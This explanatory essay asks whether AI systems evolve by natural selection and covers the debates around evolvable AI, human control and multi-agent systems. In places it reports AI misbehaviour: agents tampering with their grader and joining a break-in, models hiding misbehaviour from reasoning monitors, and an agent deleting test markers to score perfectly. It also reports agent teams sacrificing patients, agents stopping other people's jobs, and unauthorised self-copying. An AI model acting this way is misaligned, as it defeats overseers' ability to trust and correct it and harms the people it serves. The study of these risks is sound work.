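Almost every feature in the table has some living counterpart, so a sceptic could say that AI only combines old things, but the first eukaryotic cell did too. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals, plants and fungi. About two billion years ago, a bacterium began to live inside another single-celled organism, an archaeon. The bacterium could probably already use oxygen to get energy from food. The archaeon probably had some proteins like those eukaryotes use to shape their cells, since its closest living relatives have them.

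The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria in our cells. They lost most of their genes or passed them to the nucleus. Human mitochondria now have only 37 genes, while free-living bacteria usually have thousands. Neither partner can live without the other. All plants and animals are made of cells like these, and no bacterium or archaeon has given rise to anything comparable. Biologists reasonably consider the eukaryotic cell a new kind of cell, although much of what went into it already existed. They still disagree about why it mattered so much. Nick Lane and William Martin argue that mitochondria supplied far more energy per gene, but Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov dispute their figures.

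A lichen, like a eukaryotic cell, can do things that its parts cannot do alone. It consists of a fungus living with algae or bacteria that make food from sunlight, and it can grow on bare rock where the fungus alone would starve. But biologists can often grow the partners separately, whereas the parts of a eukaryotic cell have lost their independence.

AI has something like a new ability because it combines copying with the inheritance of learned skills. Suppose a thousand copies of a model look for a fault in a large program and one finds it. The developer trains the next model on what that copy did, and every copy of the next model starts out with the skill. Crayfish clones don't share what they learn. People do, but each student has to learn it again.

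AI has not yet undergone the loss of independence, so in this respect the combination is more like a lichen than a eukaryotic cell. A developer can copy a model without merging it, edit it without copying it, or train a new one and leave the old one in storage. People also decide when most of these things happen and pay for the electricity.

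## Whether AI systems evolve by natural selection

People decide which AI models to copy, retrain and retire, but this doesn't necessarily rule out natural selection. Farmers decide which cows have calves, and cattle have changed a great deal as a result. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by selection to three conditions (variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction), none of which specifies who or what does the selecting.

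Darwin used "artificial selection" for farmers choosing which plants and animals to breed, and "natural selection" for cases where nobody chooses. Much of the dispute about AI is over how much that distinction matters.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price, a chemist who had turned to genetics, published an equation for how selection changes the average of any trait. In its simplest form it is:

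change in mean trait = cov(w, z) / mean w

Here z is each population member's trait value, and w is the number of copies that member leaves. The covariance, cov(w, z), is positive if members with higher z tend to leave more copies.

Suppose a company has three equally common versions of a model, with politeness scores of 0, 1 and 2, so the mean score is 1. Customers like politeness, so the company copies the first version once, the second twice and the third three times. The six copies have a total score of 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 8, so the new mean is 8/6, or about 1.33. The equation gives the same increase. The average of w (the number of copies) times z (the score) is 8/3, and subtracting the product of the two means, 2 × 1, leaves a covariance of 2/3. Dividing by the mean number of copies, 2, gives a rise of 1/3.

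The equation would give the same result if the models had copied themselves, or if customers had chosen the versions for their speed and the fast ones happened to be polite. It measures how a trait is associated with copying but not why, so it cannot show by itself that a trait spread because it was useful.

The simple form also assumes exact copies. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the full equation, which adds a second term for the average change between parent and offspring. If the company in the example also retrains every copy so that its politeness rises by 2, the mean reaches 3.33. Selection then accounts for a seventh of the total rise, and retraining for the rest.

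This second term is probably the most important difference between AI and living things. Most genetic mutations that affect an organism's success are harmful, so organisms become better adapted mainly through selection. But developers change their models on purpose, usually for the better. So someone can accept that AI models undergo selection and still doubt that selection explains much of their improvement.

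Harris also shows that selection among AIs that design their own successors need not lead to success. Each program in a line might design one slightly worse program, with no competitors to replace the line. But if reproductive success has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of founding a line of copies like itself, the population comes to consist mostly of the most successful designs it can reach.

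### What published models inherit

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, looked for inheritance among 1.86 million models on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They drew family trees using records of which model each developer had started from. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. It had eighteen direct offspring, but only two of those had offspring of their own, so some versions reproduced much more than others.

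Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but siblings, meaning two models adapted from the same parent, were more alike than a parent and its offspring. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, because siblings would differ by two sets of changes, while a parent and its offspring would differ by only one. Laufer and colleagues conclude that developers tend to change models in the same direction, for example by dropping support for languages other than English.

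The study compared the models' published descriptions, such as their licences, languages and intended tasks, rather than their weights or behaviour. It is good evidence that models have lineages but weaker evidence of which abilities they inherit.

*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that modern AI systems do not naturally have heritable variation, because a single model cannot generate it. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) considers whole lineages, in which developers adapt models, train new ones on their output or abandon them. It argues that these lineages can meet all three conditions for natural selection. The two positions are compatible because copying a model exactly adds no variation, but the population varies if developers keep changing the copies.

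Inheritance can also destroy variation. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued, against Darwin, that if offspring were a blend of their parents, any useful new trait would soon be diluted. AI models can blend this way, although genes do not. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that training a model on the average of its parents' outputs cancels the benefit of having several parents. Combining models so that each parent keeps its strongest contribution avoids the problem, and language models merged from specialists outperformed every parent.

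Models that take part in their own copying are still experimental. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that passes on variations to its copies. At first it copied itself too accurately for selection to improve it, so the researchers built a less accurate one to study selection.

### The argument that AI will soon evolve

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a 2023 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, argues that competition between companies would favour selfish AI systems. *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026 by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, argues more cautiously that evolvable AI may soon emerge. It defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution.

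They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which whichever variants spread and persist become more common, whether or not anyone wants them to.

There is plenty of evidence that AI systems can be bred. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several examples. Researchers have improved the instructions they give language models by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. A system called AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered central ideas of machine learning.

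The evidence for the ecosystem scenario comes mainly from older and much simpler programs. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray created more than thirty years ago, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved that lacked some of the copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. The neighbours evolved resistance, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. Ray had not programmed any of these strategies. Tierra shows that software can evolve selfish behaviour without a human breeder, but its programs had no task besides copying themselves and ran in an environment built for that purpose.

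Müller and colleagues think current AI is moving closer to such an ecosystem, and their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. This system selects an AI agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent's code, and tests the new version on coding tasks. A version that does well enough joins the archive and can become a parent. An agent that gets better at coding may also get better at producing its successors.

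HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives two further reasons to worry about controlling AI. Breeding has made farm animals easier to handle, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive people. Imperfect control also favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. An AI would not need to be more intelligent than people to do harm. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread.

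Their proposals include:

- human approval before anyone deploys an AI system or lets it run on its own computers
- records of where merged models and add-on weights came from
- routine tests for deception
- licences, audits and staged releases
- ways for people to override a system, and more research on how models work inside

Above all, they want complete central human control over AI reproduction. This follows from their argument about antibiotics but is very hard to achieve, because anyone can already download the weights of many capable models and no government can recall every copy. Central control could cover new models and large data centres, but it would still be the imperfect control they warn about.

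Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want something regulators can measure. They ask of each system, "Can this system become a lineage?" To answer that, they would examine whether a system of agents can create new instances, whether its instructions or memories persist, how they vary, what favours some variants over others, and what access the system has to the outside world. They would also have developers keep records of ancestry and prohibit agents from deploying themselves without supervision. Such a test is more useful than asking whether AI in general evolves, because two companies could use the same model in very different ways.

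### Boudry's objections and the reply

The philosopher Maarten Boudry answered in July 2026 with a letter titled "Domesticated, not feral". He gives a longer version of the argument on his blog. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he accepts that evolution can work in software but denies that current AI is close to a dangerous form of it.

Boudry starts from the premise, developed with Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), that selection alone does not make anything selfish. Replying to Hendrycks, they agree that AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they "went feral" and reproduced without supervision. But they argue that the result of selection, which also turned wolves into dogs, depends on which traits help a system reproduce and on who controls its reproduction. Müller and colleagues largely accept this, since their own two scenarios depend on the same distinction.

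Boudry's next premise is that people still control the reproduction of AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine scores its agents on coding tests that people chose, so he considers it a form of breeding. Müller and colleagues had argued that control is weaker when anyone can modify an openly published model, and that users may favour versions that hold their attention or evade filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, since thousands of people with different tastes produced the breeds of dog without central oversight.

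He is right that this is not blind selection, but breeding can spread traits that no breeder wants. Farmers who bred chickens to grow quickly also got birds with weak legs. Users who prefer agreeable answers might similarly spread a model that flatters them into bad decisions. Human selection is less likely to produce a general tendency to escape from people, unless escaping also leads to more copies of the model.

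Boudry also argues that greater ability does not bring a desire for control. Chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to switch off. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent can run code and use other people's computers. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the OpenAI evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents' behavior is strong evidence against the comparison with chess programs. It also supports Boudry in one respect, because they became hard to control without any evolution in the wild.

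In biology, deception evolves because it helps the deceiver or its genes reproduce. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a language model gains no such advantage, because its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone. He regards its apparent deceptions as imitations of human writing, and adds that companies select against such behavior when they retrain their models.

In Harris's model, selection favours both ability and deception if fooling human evaluators gives an AI more descendants than its real ability alone would, even if the AI does not want descendants. Companies can also select only against deception they notice. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

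Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks rather than human judgment, but automatic tests can fail too. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine was tested on whether it falsely reported using a tool. It got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the test used to detect false reports.

Boudry's last premise is that even feral AI would probably lead to an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and the programs that detect them have been adapting to each other for decades, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The premise is plausible but has serious exceptions. Boudry mentions that humans wiped out many large animals. A fungal disease has probably also wiped out about ninety amphibian species in the past fifty years, partly because people carried it to places where the animals had no resistance. People would likewise have no experience of defending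 themselves against feral AI.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) rely mainly on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for postponing affordable measures against serious or irreversible harm. They also argue that people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures. They point to experiments in which AI systems have copied themselves, sometimes without authorisation. They claim only that this ability could make uncontrolled evolution possible, not that evolution produced it.

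Boudry responds that precaution can itself do harm, as when countries suspended a COVID vaccine over a risk of blood clots, even though the disease carried a greater risk of them. He also notes that dog breeders judged animals by outward behaviour for thousands of years. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently afterwards, a problem dog breeders did not face.

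They agree more about policy than about the evidence. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so they mainly disagree about how close the danger is and how much people should give up to avoid it.

### Whether selection would favour AI that helps people

Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them. Lo and Zhao test the idea with a mathematical model in which some AI copies use resources to help people and others use everything to make more copies. If the help makes people richer and people then support all AI equally, the copies that don't help still get the benefit, and they spread.

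Helpfulness can be an advantage if AI systems sometimes fail together. Copies that share weights and data centres are vulnerable to the same faults, and people may choose to restore the helpful ones first. Suppose good and bad years alternate. A selfish lineage triples in good years but loses 90% of its copies in bad ones, so it shrinks to 0.3 times its size every two years. A more helpful lineage only doubles in good years, but people restore enough of its copies that it loses only 40% in bad ones. It grows to 1.2 times its size every two years and eventually replaces the selfish one.

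This works only if people can tell which systems helped them and the systems cannot recover alone. Lo and Zhao find that selection favours no help at all if people identify helpers too inaccurately, or if AI can restore itself well enough, even if people judge perfectly. Judging also takes effort while everyone shares the benefits, so people may leave it to others. Even if selection favours some help, it may be too little for humans to survive.

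In the model, Butler's hope therefore depends on people maintaining certain arrangements. The model is simple, and its two kinds of behaviour leave out most of what companies care about when they decide which systems to restore. But it shows a weakness in the argument from domestication, because good behaviour that depends on people controlling reproduction may disappear once they stop.

### How fast AI could evolve

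Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve faster than organisms because it can pass on what it learns and improve by design. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, estimate how much this could matter. They simulate a population after its environment changes, when only one member in ten thousand already behaves in the best way, and count the generations until the growth lost to suboptimal behavior has fallen by 99%.

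| Mechanism | What happens in each generation | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Better-suited members leave more offspring | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Members also learn and pass on what they learned | 22 |
| Agent-directed | An agent also tries out a new variant of itself before learning | 6.2 |

The ranking is more informative than the numbers. In the simulation, every variant the agent tries moves at least slightly towards the target, an advantage real researchers don't have. The generations also have no fixed length, and one could take minutes for a short program but months for a large language model.

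Lo and Zhao also consider an agent whose test rewards the wrong behaviour. The agent approaches the wrong target as quickly as it would the right one, and trying more variants gets it there sooner. Selection by real results can eventually correct the population, but this may be very slow if the test is only slightly wrong. In an intelligence explosion, measured progress could therefore accelerate while the systems get no closer to what their makers wanted.

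### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, suggest that humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on them as a unit. An evolutionary individual varies, reproduces and passes on its organisation as a whole. A person and a phone are not one, even if the person depends on the phone, because the pair has no offspring that inherit its way of working.

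*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, a 2023 paper by the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey, distinguishes two kinds of major evolutionary transition. Some change how life stores or transmits information, and others also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. Language changed how people passed on information without making each tribe a single organism. AI might easily change how information is stored or transmitted without ever creating a new unit of selection.

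Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three ways in which a human–AI individual might begin:

- Lasting AI infrastructure: AI systems do not reproduce, but they persist and change which people or groups do well.
- Independent AI lineages: AI systems reproduce and evolve on their own, then form partnerships with people.
- Inherited AI: each child receives an AI system derived from the ones its parents used, so families pass on the combination.

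Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit the description of lasting infrastructure. Companies repeatedly retrain them and keep the improvements, but the combination of people and AI does not reproduce. Such infrastructure could therefore change human evolution without creating a new individual. Independent AI lineages would have offspring, but their interests could conflict with people's, as often happens between partners in nature.

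Inherited AI is the clearest candidate for natural selection, because the families passing it down would already be reproducing. Suppose one family's AI has learned to give excellent medical advice and another's encourages reckless investments. If their children receive copies, differences in how the families fare could affect which combinations of family and AI become common. Parents already hand down devices and accounts, but they do so irregularly, and children can easily switch to another company's AI.

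"Autogenic" means that humans made the new component, whereas most accounts of major transitions start with separate organisms that join. Starting inside another lineage does not make a new lineage likely to cooperate with it. For example, a transmissible tumour in dogs arose from one animal's cells and has evolved as it spread from dog to dog, but it never became part of a new individual.

Rainey warns that if a human–AI individual emerged, humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, despite having made the AI. The example of mitochondria shows that this is possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely it is, because people, unlike the bacterial ancestors of mitochondria, can see such a change coming and pass laws against it.

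### A model family, a population of agents and a firm

The theory is more useful for testing particular systems than AI in general. Lewontin's three conditions determine whether selection can act. A major transition in individuality also requires a new whole that reproduces and whose parts have largely lost their independence.

| | Commercial model family | Population of agents | Firm dependent on AI |
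|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Yes, mostly by design | Yes, in models, instructions and memories | Yes |
| Inheritance | Yes, through weights, data and methods | Only if new agents receive old agents' files or training | Partly, through staff, rules and software |
| Differences in reproduction | Yes, but the company decides | Usually unclear, since most agents have no offspring | Weak, since firms mostly grow instead of reproducing |
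| A new whole that reproduces | No | No | Not yet |
| Parts that cannot leave | No | No | No; staff can resign and firms can change supplier |

A commercial model family comes closest to meeting the three conditions for natural selection. A company trains several versions, keeps the ones that customers and testers prefer, and uses them to build the next generation. But it may have only a dozen versions at a time, and a manager's decision or a shortage of chips can affect which ones survive more than any trait does. Engineers also make most of the improvements deliberately, so the second term of the Price equation, which measures change between parent and offspring, is larger than the first, which measures selection. "Breeding" is a fair description of this process, though it leaves out much of the engineering.

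When agents copy instructions from one another, the instructions may evolve while the agents themselves do not. If one agent writes useful instructions for booking cheap train tickets and ten thousand others copy them, the instructions have spread, but the first agent has no descendants. This is closer to cultural evolution than to biological evolution. Running thousands of agents at once does not by itself create lineages, but the agents would form them if their owners, or the agents themselves, made new agents from the most successful ones.

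Businesses vary and compete, but a successful one usually grows rather than reproducing. Rainey suggests that AI could change this by storing a firm's knowledge, training and ways of making decisions in a form that people can copy elsewhere. The copy could recruit staff and run a similar firm. Franchises already do some of this with manuals. A restaurant chain's new branch closely resembles the old ones, but the chain usually still owns the brand and sets the rules. An AI version would come closer to reproduction if the new firm became independent, changed what it had inherited and founded further firms.

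The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller and colleagues identify two thresholds that AI has not crossed. AI does not maintain itself, because people supply its electricity and repair its hardware. It also lacks open-ended Darwinian evolution, in which new forms could keep appearing without people setting the limits. An AI that copied itself once would not cross either threshold.

### Whether a major transition would be a Singularity

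By Vinge's definition, a major transition involving AI would be a Singularity only if it produced greater-than-human intelligence. It might not, because simple AI systems could become independent lineages and do great damage without being more intelligent than humans. Müller and colleagues think the ability to evolve towards greater complexity may be a more important milestone than human-level AI, which is the usual focus.

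A Singularity could also occur without a major transition. One superintelligence might run for centuries, improving its own programs without ever producing offspring. That would be a momentous change, but it would not be evolution by natural selection, which needs a population. Good's intelligence explosion involves successive machines, but each could replace the last without competition between variants.

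The speeds may differ greatly too. If families passed on AI from parents to children, ten generations would take about 250 years, even if the AI improved every week. Vinge's hard takeoff would be over early in the first generation. Independent AI lineages, or firms that reproduced through AI, could evolve much faster. Only these faster routes fit easily with a Singularity that people would experience as sudden.

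The two ideas overlap most in Sandberg's phase-transition sense of "singularity", a shift to a new form of organisation. In *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026), Rob Brooks counts only seven or eight major transitions in nearly four billion years, so another would be extraordinary. James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas also use major transitions, but to explain how intelligence could grow through societies of agents.

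Even then, major transition theory conflicts with the unpredictability claim. It predicts that the parts of a human–AI individual would lose independence and that conflicts between them would threaten the whole unless something limited those conflicts, although it cannot predict what the individual would want or invent. If those predictions came true, at least one old model of the future would still hold. People could check the predictions during the transition, for example by seeing whether a firm that switched off its AI could still do business and whether the AI could find another firm to run.

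## Intelligence in networks and societies of agents

A society of agents could become very intelligent without becoming a single evolutionary individual, much as a city can build an underground railway without reproducing. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect something like this in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay for *Science*. They think people have almost certainly been wrong, for decades, to picture the Singularity as "a single, titanic mind" that improves itself until it is godlike.

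They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social group, not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any member could. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. They write that the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

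Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue this sequence, because language models learned from the record of people's dealings with one another. In the future they describe, eight billion people work with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. An agent with a hard problem copies itself, gives each copy part of the work and combines the results. A copy that gets stuck can do the same. People stay involved, sometimes directing many agents each and sometimes sharing one. Evans and colleagues compare the result to a growing city and write that, in a real sense, the intelligence explosion "is already here".

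### Whether the Singularity ever meant a single mind

The first work Evans and colleagues cite for the Singularity, Vinge's 1993 talk, fits their description badly. One of its four routes to superhuman intelligence was large networks that "wake up" together with their users. Vinge thought people vastly underestimated the Internet, which he described as a combined human and machine tool with "millions of humanly intelligent agents (ourselves)". He suggested that researchers treat a team working over a local network as a "combination organism" and invent rules of order for it. He expected a strongly superhuman mind to be a "Society of Mind", the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made of many smaller parts, and thought some of the parts might be about as capable as people.

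Vinge's 1998 ranking of scenarios by likelihood is further evidence. He put first a very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution", meaning that the intelligence would be spread over a great many small connected processors. He ranked "Metaman", a gentle takeoff in which people and their machines gradually form a larger whole, lower down, tied with the enhancement of individual people. Evans and colleagues predict something close to Metaman, which Vinge thought less likely than a sudden takeoff.

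Critics are right that some accounts of the Singularity center on a single intelligence. Good's argument begins with one ultraintelligent machine, and films usually show a single computer taking over. Bostrom has also written about a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, but he allowed that this could be a world government, which would contain billions of minds.

Vinge expected pieces of minds to merge, whereas Evans and colleagues want the members of a network to stay separate enough to check each other, as courts check governments. The members of such a network could still merge later if they found it useful.

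### Firms and markets as superhuman intelligences

In the 1998 discussion, Damien Sullivan argued that societies already contain superhuman intelligences, because language, writing, contracts and prices let people combine into organisations that can do what no member could, and later separate and recombine. He had pointed out that no one person understands a Boeing 747. The American moon programme formed in this way and dissolved when the country would no longer support it. The chief executive of a large firm has an ordinary mind but makes decisions that rest on a superhuman amount of other people's work. Sullivan concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, "the Singularity happened already". He thought that direct links between brains would transform individual lives but would mostly just make organisations more efficient.

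On this view, the East India Company was a superhuman intelligence, and the Singularity has no special connection with AI. Bostrom avoids that result in *Superintelligence* by defining "collective superintelligence" as a large number of smaller minds whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system across many general fields. No existing firm can qualify, because it would have to outperform all existing systems, including itself.

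Bostrom expected collectives to do less well on problems that people cannot easily divide, such as choosing a chess move. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game over the Internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. They discussed the position online, and several strong young players advised them. They played far better than most of them could have alone, but Kasparov won.

In the conference paper *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason to expect more from groups of AI agents than from a single model. One model that learns many different tasks has to compromise between them, whereas a system of specialists can send each task to the right one. In their analysis, the single model's error shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/D), where N is the number of training examples and D is the number of ways in which all the tasks together can vary. A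 specialist has to deal with only d of these, so its error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving the error takes about a million times as many examples if D is 20, but only 32 times as many if d is 5.

The comparison favours the specialists because it assumes that tasks separate cleanly, that the system almost never sends one to the wrong specialist, and that the single model cannot learn the simpler structure. In practice, tasks can overlap, as when learning Spanish helps a model with Italian. Many large language models also already contain specialised parts and a mechanism that chooses between them, so the benefits of specialisation do not require separate agents.

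Cost is perhaps a better reason to expect a system of many agents. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, summarises an argument by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues that general AI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so people would use cheaper, specialised agents for many of them, and general intelligence could emerge from the group without anyone building it on purpose.

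### Debate inside one model

Evans and colleagues also claim that a society already exists inside some single models. Their evidence is *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that two of them wrote with three other researchers. Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to four ordinary language models and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. The researchers then used another AI model to look for signs of conversation in the written steps, such as asking a question and answering it, or changing to another point of view.

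The signs were much more common in the reasoning models, even after the researchers controlled for text length. DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than the ordinary model built from the same base to ask and answer its own questions, 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile opposing views. On one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five distinct voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions. The ordinary model worked straight through the problem and got the answer wrong.

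Kim and colleagues tested whether the judge could tell voices apart by giving it transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This is fairly good, but it does not show that a model's reasoning contains separate speakers.

In a smaller reasoning model, the researchers then found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and turned it up while the model did arithmetic puzzles. One puzzle was to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Turning the pattern down reduced accuracy to 23.8%. Randomly chosen conversational patterns helped much less than the surprise pattern, raising accuracy only about four points more than patterns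 unrelated to conversation did.

Training gave a similar result. Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model almost entirely for correct answers, and it began to question and contradict itself without any reward for doing so. Models that had first studied examples of dialogue also learned faster than models that had studied monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps, one model had reached 38% accuracy with dialogue and 28% with monologue, though the same model without either kind of preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue version. At step 150, a second model was at 40% with dialogue and 18% with monologue. These were small models doing simple tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the best models.

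The experiments are good evidence that this style of reasoning helps, but it is less clear that the style is social. Turning up "surprise" also made the model check its work much more often, which a person can do alone. The voices share one set of weights, have access to everything the others have written, and work toward the same answer. Human groups often do well because their members know different things and make different mistakes. A single model's voices can approach a problem from different directions, but they can't add facts that the model lacks.

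Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. They add that some theories treat all individual thought as conversation that people have learned to hold privately. The newsletter Import AI (2026) concludes from this and related findings that language models "are becoming alive", but none of these experiments tested that claim.

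If internal debate makes a mind plural, then a huge machine that argued with itself would be plural, and so would most people. Evans and colleagues' prediction that the next intelligence explosion will be plural would then fit almost any outcome. The prediction is more informative if "plural" means separate systems that can hold different information and refuse to go along with each other.

### Fruit, groups and primate brains

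Evans and colleagues write that primate intelligence "scaled with social group size, not habitat difficulty". They cite a 1998 paper by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who had found that primates with a relatively large neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, tend to live in larger groups. He proposed that this is because keeping track of friends, rivals and their relationships takes a lot of brain capacity.

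In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues tested this with data on more than 140 primate species, far more than earlier studies had used. After accounting for body size and how closely the species were related, they found that diet predicted brain size but group size did not. Fruit eaters had brains about 25% larger than leaf eaters of the same weight. Fruit supplies more energy than leaves. It also makes an animal's habitat more difficult, because the animal has to remember where the trees are and when their fruit ripens.

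This does not refute Dunbar completely. DeCasien's group measured whole brains, while Dunbar measured the neocortex, and neither is the same as intelligence. In another 2017 study, Lauren Powell and colleagues also found little effect of group size but warned that results in this field change with the data set. Still, the evidence is too divided to say flatly that groups mattered and habitats did not. Orangutans, which spend most of their time alone or with their young, are hard to reconcile with that claim.

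The claims about language and writing still hold, because they do not depend on what happened to earlier primates. But the step from apes to humans involved a much larger brain as well as culture. Evans and colleagues are therefore wrong that no earlier leap in intelligence involved better individual brains, and a future leap could involve both better models and better organisation.

### How well groups of agents work now

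Groups of agents can already do remarkable work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. But it also cites studies in which one agent often matched a team of similar agents, and in which coordination made agents less accurate on tasks whose steps had to be done in order.

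Their own experiments concern agents that work for different people. In one, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Sometimes a single agent served everyone, and sometimes each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, the team that could communicate achieved 30%, and a team that could not communicate achieved 7%.

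As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen members, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. By contrast, agents based on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking.

More conversation between agents did not always help. In a simulated clinic where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81.0% of cases when they could not message each other, compared with 69.5% when they could. The agents without messaging could still coordinate through the calendar and shared notes on each patient.

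Three instructions, including one to book each urgent patient before ending the call, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent's success rate without them was 84.3%. For the shared budget, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value let teams of four and eight beat the single agent, but teams of sixteen still did not.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had a common goal. Either one agent or a team of nine was asked to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would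 be $1,445.

The teams sacrificed patients to save money much more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was only 1 and 5 points for the two weakest models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model alone therefore does not show how a team of its copies will behave.

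Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed when bystanders in an emergency each leave it to someone else to help. Each agent worked on its own part of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients, or fix it once they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents on that task, but less on the news task.

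Letting the agents chat as a group and review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and have the manager write down what a safe system must do.

This supports Evans and colleagues' proposal that people should control large numbers of agents through institutions with well-defined roles, as a courtroom relies on the roles of judge and lawyer regardless of who fills them. In the experiment, giving one agent such a role changed the outcome although the model stayed the same. The results give less support to their idea that conflict is a resource, since mutual criticism alone achieved little. All the teams used Claude models, so other companies' models might behave differently.

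### What happened on Moltbook

Evans and colleagues call OpenClaw and Moltbook "embryonic glimpses" of a world with billions of interacting minds. Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026, and within days its agents seemed to have founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but security researchers found that people ran them from about 17,000 accounts.

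*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to separate autonomous agents from those prompted by people. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, but a person can tell it to post at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean for each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. A ratio below 0.5 suggested an autonomous agent, and a ratio above 1 suggested human prompting. By this test, 15.3% of the accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were under human influence and the rest were unclear.

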